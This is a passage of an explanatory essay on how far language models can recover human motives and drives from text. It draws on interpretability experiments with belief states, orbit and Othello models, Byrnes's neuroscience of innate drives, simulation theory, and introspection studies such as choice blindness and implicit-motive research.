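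Corielli shows this with a process that sometimes alternates strictly between two symbols and sometimes picks them at random. Suppose Ruth's last three replies to invitations were yes, no and yes. She may be alternating because she visits her mother every other weekend, or she may in effect be tossing a coin. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the visits are now four times as likely, because they guarantee that her answer changes both times, while a coin would produce both changes with probability 0.25. An ideal reader therefore gives the visits a probability of 0.8 and expects a "no" next time with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If Ruth is really tossing a coin, the correct probability is 0.5, but the reader has made no mistake, and a larger model trained for longer would also give 0.9.

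Outside information can help if it is reliable enough. Suppose a friend reports that Ruth's answers are random. If the friend is right 90 percent of the time, the probability of the visits falls from 0.8 to about 0.31. If the friend is right only 70 percent of the time, it falls to about 0.63, so the reader still favours the wrong explanation. Corielli proves that the report changes which explanation the reader favours only when its reliability exceeds the reader's existing confidence, here 0.8. Only a perfectly reliable source would reduce the probability of the wrong explanation to zero.

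Corielli's condition concerns the next word, and a text can satisfy it without revealing anything about the writer's motives, as Ruth's stock excuses do.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, study recovery directly. They ask how often a reader could work out what a speaker meant (M) from an utterance (U) without its context (C), and split the reader's uncertainty into two parts:

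H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H stands for uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that context would remove. Together they limit how often any reader can be right, however much other text they have seen. The same reasoning applies to motives. If Ruth's exhaustion, dislike, thrift and shyness were equally common and equally likely to produce her note, a reader with only the note could name the right motive at most a quarter of the time.

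Cheng and Cotterell tested their limit on 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often leave out a pronoun that the situation makes obvious, and a fifth of the lines omitted one. The estimated ceiling for naming the intended pronoun was about 93 percent. A crude rule, which chose the pronoun if it was present and "I" otherwise, scored 85 percent, and classifiers trained on the internal activity of six modern models did not do considerably better. The models were given each line in isolation, which makes the result less discouraging. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so a model with fifty of Ruth's previous messages has some of the context that the subtitle lines lacked.

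### A task without a human ceiling

Yudkowsky drew two conclusions from his examples, and commenters on his post disputed how they were connected. The first is that training would keep pushing a model to improve at predicting text even after it matched the best human, because it would still make errors. The second is that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, since their task is "different from and harder than" being a human.

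Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the first conclusion but objected to the reasoning behind the second. He argued that "being an actual human" is not a task in the sense that predicting text is, so it is unclear what it means to call one harder than the other. Much of what human brains do is also prediction. Predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would require understanding almost anything a person might look at, which makes it about as open-ended as predicting the internet. Comparing perfect text prediction with ordinary human vision means comparing perfect performance on one task with adequate performance on another. Kulveit thinks the real differences between GPTs and people are in the data they receive and how they are built.

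Defenders replied that the disputed sentence compares the task with a level of ability, and means only that human ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly. One added that this is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, but that many people don't realize it's true of predicting text. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he had meant.

That reply defends the sentence but weakens the step to the second conclusion. If nearly every task can be done better than humans do it, we can't infer much about how a model will think from the fact that this is also true of text prediction. A reviewer made the related point that an argument for different thinking should rest on whether the task is different, not whether it is harder. The same reviewer called the post a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized.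 The bold claim here was that GPTs *are* predictors and not imitators or simulators, and the modest one was that developers train them on a prediction task.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the task a system was trained on doesn't determine how it thinks. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing arithmetic thinks about numbers, not about having children. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. Alexander describes Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks its position in the line using helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates them to make comparisons. Human typists aren't aware of doing this, but he notes that neuroscientists have found similarly strange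 shapes in the brain cells that track location.

This is a reason not to be confident either way. A model that predicts what Ruth writes might represent her homesickness much as her sister does, or it might use an arrangement no person would recognise. Finding out which requires looking inside the model.

Rewarding an ability also doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire it. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, report that ordinary next-token training can fail to produce an accurate predictor on certain tasks. The 7 bits in the quiz example are an incentive, and only experiments can show whether models respond to such incentives.

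### Models that track hidden states

Nobody has a complete record of what moved the people who wrote the text on the internet, so a model's inferences about their motives are hard to check. Researchers avoid this problem by generating the training text themselves, with a process whose hidden workings they know.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov models, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. A reader sees only the symbols. An ideal reader keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

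One of their machines repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. Suppose a reader who joins at an unknown point sees 0 and then 1. Only the fixed 0 followed by the fixed 1 fits both digits, so the next digit is the random one, with a 50 percent chance of being 1. A reader who sees 1 and then 0 is less certain where the machine is in its cycle. The machine is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next, so the next digit again has a 50 percent chance of being 1.

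The two readers make the same prediction about the next digit, but their different beliefs lead to different predictions about the digit after that. The first reader knows it will be 0, while the second gives 0 only a 25 percent chance. A reader who ignored this distinction because it didn't affect the next prediction would soon predict worse. Predicting Ruth poses the same problem if she would write the same excuse today whether she was tired or hostile, but different replies next month.

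Shai and colleagues tested whether trained models keep such distinctions. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on the output of these machines. They then looked for a linear formula that would convert a model's internal activity into the ideal reader's beliefs. For a machine with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted on a triangle. The same fractal appeared in the trained transformer's activity. It emerged gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled which beliefs belonged to which inputs.

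Another machine emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal reader of its output has 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The transformer kept these states distinct, even though it didn't need to for predicting the next token. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well, at 0.31. The information was spread across the model's layers, and the last layer alone did not hold it well.

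These machines had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers used the beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six ordinary language models already trained on human text. The researchers gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly invented, choosing processes that the models could learn to predict well from the prompt alone. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the part of the activity that the probes had identified to represent an appropriate belief, the predictions stayed about as good as before, but an unrelated belief made them much worse. The models were therefore using the beliefs to predict, though not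 fully, because for most processes and models the internal activity contained enough information to predict better than the final outputs did.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to Ruth's correspondence than strings of letters are, hiding an artificial variable in English prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. After about 20 tokens on average, the nudge moved to one of the two neighbouring directions, much as a writer's mood might drift. The text still looked natural. Jerpelea then trained a small model from scratch on the documents, with no indication that the variable existed.

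A probe of this student model identified the active direction correctly 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing among the eight. An ideal observer, who knew the rules of the ring and the exact probabilities of the model that wrote the text, reached 76.2 percent. Each token carried only about a tenth of a bit of evidence about the variable, so the student had evidently learned from very small gains in prediction, which makes the 0.03 bits at stake in Ruth's apologies look less negligible. But the hidden variable had only eight values and behaved the same way throughout some 100 million tokens. A motive peculiar to one person, which appears in a handful of letters, gives a model far less to learn from.

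People also usually have more than one motive at a time. Jerpelea describes a 2026 follow-up in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on text shaped by several hidden factors at once. The models represented a separate estimate of each factor in nearly independent parts of their activity. So a model could, in principle, track Ruth's tiredness and her dislike of Daniel separately, and account for both when she turned him down.

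### A model that predicts orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got a much less favorable result with planets. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

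Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns, about 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It predicted positions very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

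To find out what law the model was following, the researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. The formulas were nonsense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and the distance between planet and sun did not appear. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

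Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on game transcripts chose legal moves about 90 percent of the time or more. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, the models also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The researchers concluded that the models had recovered "enough of" the board to work out which moves could come next.

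### Why both results can hold

Part of the explanation is that prediction requires beliefs about hidden states but does not require a concept of force. In the experiments by Shai and colleagues, an optimal predictor needs the ideal beliefs by definition. A planet's next position, as Kepler's success shows, follows from its recent positions and the shape of its orbit. The orbit model could therefore predict it without computing a force, and training did not penalise the model for lacking Newton's law.

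The belief-state experiments tested for information that a model holds while making its usual predictions, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model relies on such information when learning something new from a few examples. A model could predict well and still fail the second test if it has learned many local rules that each work only in familiar conditions.

The Othello findings are harder to reconcile with the belief-state results. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, so by Shai and colleagues' reasoning, a good predictor should distinguish them. The models may have done so in their middle layers, while the further training drew mainly on the last layers, where such distinctions tend to fade. Or the models may have been too imperfect as predictors to need the full board. Neither group's experiments show which explanation is right.

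The belief-state experiments make it likely that a model will track any hidden cause, including a motive, that shifts people's words in a regular way, even slightly. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* provides more limited support from natural language, reporting that large language models encode the mixture of topics behind a document. But the orbit experiment suggests that what a model tracks may fall short of a motive in the ordinary sense. Ruth's friends use a single idea, her shyness, to explain how she answers invitations, where she sits on a train and why she dreads her own birthday. A model might predict her equally well in all three situations using three unrelated rules.

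Her messages alone might never show the difference, since the rules and the single idea would lead to the same predictions wherever the model had enough data. A researcher could test for the difference by adapting Vafa and colleagues' method. They could teach the model a few facts about Ruth in an unfamiliar setting, such as which jobs she volunteers for at a new workplace, and see whether it predicts what else she does there as someone who understood her shyness would.

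## Why is it easier to have a drive than to reverse-engineer one?

A drive moves the person who has it whether or not she understands it, but an observer has to infer it from what she does or writes. A baby can cry for milk without a theory of hunger. Ruth could likewise be shy without working anything out, though her friends may have needed years to recognize that she is.

### How a drive works in its owner

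In *Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain. It starts life producing useless signals and improves with experience. The genome specifies the circuits of the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of this subsystem's jobs is to send reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes calls the components of the brain's reward function "innate drives."

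Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the detailed rules in tax software. Roughly, its rule for hunger is to respond to under-nourishment by producing a hunger sensation, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, slowing growth and fertility, and reducing sensitivity to pain. The learner then discovers how to get food in its own surroundings, which might mean crying at six months old and walking to the canteen at age thirty. Similar learners can acquire very different habits if their rewards differ. In his deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, while a human's rewards high social status.

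On this account, a goal such as getting out of debt is not a drive, because the hypothalamus has no concept of debt, or of a party. So if Ruth's shyness is innate, some circuit must make parties unpleasant for her without being able to recognise one. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes Byrnes's proposed solution, perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one innate reaction, such as crying or getting goosebumps, from what the person is thinking. After a few bad evenings at parties, one of Ruth's Thought Assessors might learn to predict alarm when she thinks of a party, and that prediction could be enough to put her off going.

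Ruth can go through all of this without knowing why she stays at home. Natural selection didn't require a theory either, since animals that ate when short of energy left more descendants than those that didn't. A drive can even stop being useful without its owner noticing. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has pushed the two schedules apart, but the caribou still migrate by day length.

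### What neuroscience supports

The best evidence concerns hunger. AgRP neurons, a type of cell in the hypothalamus, become much more active when an animal goes without food. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) engineered mice so that light switched these neurons on. They stimulated well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, turned off the light and then offered food. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. In another test, the stimulated mice pressed a lever that delivered food 223 times on average, and a lever that did nothing only 28 times. Every mouse ate heavily after its first stimulation, so the mice had not needed to learn what the signal meant.

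Evidence for other drives is similar but more limited. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular cells in the steering subsystem made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, or made them act as if isolated. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Their own argument rests on atlases of the mouse brain, which show the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex largely repeats the same types. We would expect this pattern if the genome encodes many separate drives in the deep regions while the cortex learns from experience, though other explanations might also fit.

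The details of Byrnes's theory are much less secure. The sympathetic essay in Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it properly might take brain-mapping megaprojects. The social drives are especially uncertain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes says that they had stumped him since 2019, and offers a hypothesis. One part of it is "approval reward", which makes it pleasant when someone who is paying attention to us seems to feel good, and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he estimates that it fires thousands of times a day in most people, but accepts that nobody knows exactly how it works. It is well established that circuits in the hypothalamus can make an animal hungry, but the claim that similar circuits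 make Ruth shy is still a guess.

### A diary of 100 lunches

Suppose an observer has a diary of Ruth's last 100 lunches and wants to know why she eats when she does. She may eat because she is hungry or because it is noon. On 98 of the days she was hungry at noon and ate at noon, so those entries fit both explanations equally well.

The explanations disagree about the other two days. On one, Ruth had a huge late breakfast and didn't eat at noon. On the other, she missed breakfast and had lunch at eleven. Suppose the hunger explanation gives what she did on each of these days a probability of 0.9, and the noon explanation gives it 0.3. Each day then multiplies the odds in favour of hunger by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and the whole diary multiplies them by

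1⁹⁸ × 3² = 9

An observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would now give hunger a probability of 0.9. But one who began by thinking the noon explanation nine times as likely, perhaps because everyone else in Ruth's office keeps strict hours, would now be undecided. Seeing more ordinary lunches wouldn't change either observer's estimate.

An experiment would help a lot. Suppose Ruth agrees to eat a huge late breakfast on ten more days, and then doesn't eat at noon on nine of them. Each of those nine days multiplies the odds favouring hunger by 3. The tenth divides them by 7, because eating at noon has a probability of 0.1 under the hunger explanation and 0.7 under the noon explanation. Together, the ten days favour hunger by 3⁹/7, or about 2,800 to 1. A system that learns only from existing text can't run this experiment, so it depends on somebody having written about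 enough unusual days.

The model also depends on the writer having recorded the right details. If the diary doesn't mention breakfast, meetings could explain the two unusual entries just as well.

The two explanations can also overlap. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which animals could be made to eat when they didn't need food by situations they had learned to associate with hunger, and signs of danger could stop them eating when they did need it. If Ruth has eaten at noon for years, the clock may now make her hungry. The observer would then be wrong to treat her punctuality as evidence against hunger.

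Ruth has none of these problems. She gets hungry, and she eats.

### From a drive to a sentence

The diary at least records when Ruth ate. Most writing is further removed from drives, because learning, culture and planning all affect how a drive turns into words.

Drives influence what people learn. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons soon after birth had trouble learning where to find food but performed normally in a water maze and in a test of learned fear. Ruth may similarly know every bakery between the station and her office because she was often hungry on that walk. If she later writes directions telling a friend to turn left at the bakery, her earlier hunger has helped shape the sentence, though she may not be hungry as she writes it.

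Culture changes how the same drive appears. Ruth might suggest lunch at half past twelve in London and at two in Madrid, even if she is just as hungry in both cities. Culture also affects which reasons she gives. She can tell a colleague that she is starving, but she may be less willing to say that she wants him to like her.

Planning can even reverse the behaviour that a drive would usually produce. If Ruth is saving for a flat, she may walk past the bakery hungry and write, "Packed lunch again. £340 saved this month!" Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that people who save like this usually get a reward immediately, because they feel proud and imagine their friends' approval. If he is right, Ruth's wish to be liked strongly influenced her sentence about money, though most readers would say she is giving up a pleasure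 now for a reward later. He doesn't offer an experiment to support this, and someone who cared only about the flat could have written the same words.

An observer who wants to recover Ruth's drive has to work backwards through all these steps. Ruth only has to go forwards, which is easier. Yudkowsky gives the similar example of a writer who multiplies two primes and leaves the reader to factor the product.

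### Using oneself as a model

People can work out what someone wants by imagining themselves in the same situation, and they rarely calculate odds from a diary. If Daniel hears that Ruth missed breakfast, he can imagine missing his own and notice that he would want an early lunch. Philosophers call this simulation. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed in 1986 that people often understand each other this way, and Alvin Goldman developed the idea in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The main rival, theory-theory, holds that people rely on a body of knowledge about minds, including generalisations such as "people who haven't eaten want food". Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that children revise this knowledge much as scientists revise their theories.

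Simulation is a shortcut because Daniel doesn't need to know how hunger works. His own hypothalamus makes him hungry, so he can imagine missing breakfast and draw on his experience of hunger. An observer that doesn't get hungry would have to learn the same things from other evidence.

Some of the evidence for simulation comes from people who lack a particular feeling. A woman known as SM, whose amygdala was destroyed by disease, felt little fear and had trouble recognising it in faces, which suggested that she needed to feel fear to recognise it. But in 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she wasn't looking at people's eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally.

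In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve people born unable to feel pain, a closer parallel to a model without drives. These people rated the pain of injuries described in words about as other people did, and were just as ready to see pain in facial expressions. But they tended to underestimate the pain in videos of injuries that didn't show how the victim reacted. They had evidently learned a lot about pain from what others said and showed, and struggled most when they had to imagine the feeling themselves. This is encouraging for a system that learns from text, if people have written about the feeling in question.

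In 1992, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols objected to the idea that people predict others by simulation, which means running their own minds. If people did this, they should correctly predict even strange behaviour, as long as they would behave the same way themselves. Ellen Langer had found in 1975 that people who chose their own lottery ticket wanted more than $8 on average to sell it, while people who were handed a ticket wanted about $2. Stich and Nichols pointed out that this result surprises people, although they would presumably do the same. Defenders of simulation reply that imagining a ticket is a poor substitute for holding one. Many researchers, including Goldman, now think that people combine simulation with theory.

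Simulation can also go wrong because the observer's own state distorts it. In 2003 Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to think the hikers would suffer more from thirst than hunger.

The errors can be larger when the other person has unusual motives. Byrnes gives the example of "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. He says most people who hear of it assume the donor really wants the money and status. They can't imagine being moved by such a plan, so they substitute a motive that would move them.

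People make similar mistakes about animals. Many owners believe that their dogs look guilty after stealing food. In a 2009 experiment, Alexandra Horowitz sometimes misled owners about whether their dogs had eaten a forbidden treat. She found that the "guilty look" depended on whether the owners scolded the dogs, not on whether the dogs had eaten the treat. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes points out that people can feel sympathy for a teddy bear and withhold it from other human beings.

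### Are drives simple enough to find?

A natural objection is that the drives underlying human motivation are simple and the complicated part is learned. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits, and the whole genome would fit in about 775 megabytes. Only part of it concerns the brain, and a smaller part concerns drives. According to this objection, a good learner with most of the internet to read should be able to find something so small.

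Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose emphasise in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that innate drives are simple. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes agrees that they are simple compared with a large trained model. He guesses that the drives most relevant to AI safety, such as those behind compassion, would take "probably hundreds of lines of pseudocode" to write down. But nobody knows what those lines are, so he doesn't see how it helps that there are so few.

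The objection is right that there is probably enough text. Picking out one description from all those that are *n* bits long takes about *n* bits of evidence. If describing compassion takes 300 lines, at a generous 30 bits each, the description is 9,000 bits long. The lunch diary supplied log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so about 2,800 equally informative diaries would be enough if each provided new evidence, and language models are trained on far more text than that.

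But a learner can have enough evidence to recognise the right answer and still be unable to find it. There are 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of that length, far too many to try. The learner has to improve its guess gradually, which works only if a guess slightly closer to the truth also makes slightly better predictions. The text may also lack some of the evidence needed, since two different drives can lead people to write the same things.

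Hunger shows how hard the search can be, even for scientists who can do experiments. According to the textbook account, hormones gradually activate the AgRP neurons as an animal runs short of energy, and the neurons keep it eating until its hormones recover. But when researchers recorded these neurons in awake mice, the sight or smell of food silenced them within seconds, often before the first bite. Chen and colleagues showed that the neurons could still cause eating, because their activity makes food more rewarding for tens of minutes afterwards. The same explanation doesn't work for thirst. Stimulating thirst neurons for an hour didn't change how much mice drank after the stimulation stopped.

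Other questions remain open. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (2017) reports that destroying the AgRP neurons of newborn mice barely affects their eating, while adult mice that lose them starve. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (Cassano, Barrile and colleagues, 2025) notes that not every experiment on adults has found a reduction in eating. A 2021 review, *Obesity*, says it is controversial whether the neurons work mainly by making food more rewarding or by making it unpleasant to go without, though Ruth would eat the same lunch either way.

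People can still predict each other's hunger, and they did so for thousands of years before anyone discovered AgRP neurons. A model doesn't need to know how Ruth's hypothalamus works to predict what she writes. It may be enough to know that she eats earlier after a small breakfast and gets irritable in long meetings. The simplicity argument is therefore more persuasive when the aim is to learn a drive's usual effects than when it is to recover the drive itself.

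The difference between having a drive and inferring one matters in unusual conditions. Cassano and colleagues found that mice on 40 percent of their normal food drank more saccharin, a sweetener with no calories, and that switching on the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice had the same effect. Someone who had learned that hungry animals look for energy might expect hungry mice to ignore saccharin.

Byrnes similarly argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback captures adults' preferences, which are related to innate drives but far from identical to them. On his account, the innate basis of laughter is a reaction to mild signs of danger when an animal is otherwise safe, as when one rat tickles or chases another in play. An adult's sense of humour develops from this reaction through years of learning. A model could therefore learn to judge jokes very well without representing anything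 about tickling.

Byrnes says he might agree with Pope and Belrose that human feedback captures adult preferences well. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a developer needs those preferences or the drives behind them. Adult preferences may be enough for predicting what adults write. Someone who wanted to build a machine that develops compassion as a child does would need the drives, and couldn't work out what to build just from knowing that the drives are simple.

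### Learning what someone wants without wanting it

An observer who works out exactly what someone wants may still not want it too. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines an observer who sees a man called Ahmed in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream, expects to get it by queuing, and gets it a few minutes later. An observer who already likes ice cream now knows how to get some, but one who doesn't like it has no reason to join the queue, despite having learned just as much about Ahmed. Byrnes points out that hunters also work out what an animal wants, and use that knowledge to kill it.

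Most people do pick up wants from others, but Byrnes attributes this to drives they already have, such as the wish to fit in. We become more likely to try skateboarding if someone we admire takes it up, and less likely if someone we despise does. We learn the same facts about skateboarding in both cases, so the facts alone can't explain the difference.

The queue example doesn't rule out learning that produces the knowledge and the behaviour together. Byrnes thinks that training a language model on human text works this way.

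## How much of people's motives gets into what they write?

Writers often give reasons for their own behaviour. Ruth may tell her sister that she turned Daniel down because she was tired. What a language model can learn about motives from such a sentence depends on how well people explain themselves.

### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers asked whether position might have mattered.

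In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such tests, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

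Nisbett and Wilson thought such explanations come from shared beliefs about what usually causes what. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked had come. To test this idea, Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, gave women a file on a job applicant and varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence someone. Their guesses correlated with the women's reports at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the quality being rated. Both groups were very accurate about what affected ratings of intelligence, where the culture has clear views on what counts as evidence, and much less accurate about the other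 qualities.

An explanation that an outsider could guess is also one that a language model could predict, whether or not it is right.

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny it. Someone who works from left to right and keeps preferring the latest pair unless it seems worse will end up choosing the pair on the right without considering position. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much better while doing a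 task than when someone later asks them why they did it.

A motive is also different from whatever tips a choice. The shoppers presumably knew they wanted to pick the best stockings, but they were wrong about why one pair seemed better. Similarly, Ruth could be right that she stayed at home because she was tired, and not realise that she would have gone if Daniel had asked her before lunch.

### Reasons for choices people never made

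In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that nobody was running experiments to build on it. They followed it up with an experiment that used a card trick.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent even counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to spot.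 The researchers called this choice blindness.

Some of the reasons people gave can't have caused their original choice because they fitted only the swapped-in face, as when someone who had picked a blonde praised the woman's dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the face they had really chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile, so the explanations sometimes kept traces of the real choice. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices, so a model that read the transcripts would have had little to help it tell the two apart.

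Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. In those interviews, the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces, and 84 percent of the people who had missed every swap said they would have noticed.

Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the experiment in a shop, secretly swapping the jams and teas that customers had chosen, and customers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, at least half of the swaps went undetected. A choice of jam matters little, but in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed people's answers to a survey about moral issues, and 69 percent accepted at least one of two reversed statements. Many then argued for the opposite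 of what they had first said.

The experiments show that people can give a sincere and detailed reason without any memory of the real one. This doesn't mean that people usually invent their reasons. Outside a laboratory, the photograph you are explaining is the one you chose, and its features may well be why you chose it.

### Motives in invented stories

People may reveal more about their motives when they are not trying to explain them. Since the 1950s, psychologists have looked for signs of motives in short stories that people make up about pictures. *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021) describes implicit motives as unconscious dispositions to seek certain kinds of reward. The three that researchers study most are achievement (the pleasure of mastering something difficult), affiliation (the pleasure of close and friendly contact) and power (the pleasure of having an effect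 on other people).

In the usual test, a person sees four to eight pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to a passenger, and spends about five minutes writing a story about each. A trained scorer then counts how often each motive appears in the stories. For example, the captain talking the passenger into changing his plans counts towards power, and the two being old friends who make up after a quarrel counts towards affiliation. According to *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, scorers usually have to reach more than 85 percent agreement with experts before they can score new stories, and scoring one person's stories takes 20 to 30 minutes.

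The scoring rules came from experiments in which researchers aroused a motive in some people but not in others. To arouse the power motive, for example, they had one group hear a charismatic speech while another heard a neutral travel report. Both groups then wrote stories, and the researchers treated imagery that was more common in the speech group's stories as a sign of the power motive. This is better evidence than a theorist's guess about what power-hungry people write, because it shows that changing the motive changes the text.

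People's story scores are only weakly related to what they say about their own motives. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples with 6,151 people and found an average correlation of 0.13 between story scores and self-reports of the same motive. If both scores follow bell curves, about 54 percent of people who are above average on one would be above average on the other, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power. The differences between the three were too uncertain to show whether people are reluctant to admit that they enjoy power.

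David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in 1989 that the two measures capture separate systems, one driven by feeling and the other by a person's self-image. According to Illinois State University's *Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives*, they concluded that stories better predict trends in behaviour over time, while self-reports better predict immediate choices. Suppose Ruth calls herself a loner on a questionnaire but fills her stories with reunions. On this theory, the questionnaire better predicts whether she accepts Daniel's next invitation, and the stories better predict how often she rings her friends over the next five years.

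William Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis of achievement research gave partial support. Story scores predicted behaviour best when the task itself was rewarding, and questionnaires predicted it best when other people set the goals or offered the rewards. Schultheiss and Köllner report that people with high achievement scores often do well running their own businesses but poorly in jobs that mainly involve managing others, where people with high power scores tend to rise.

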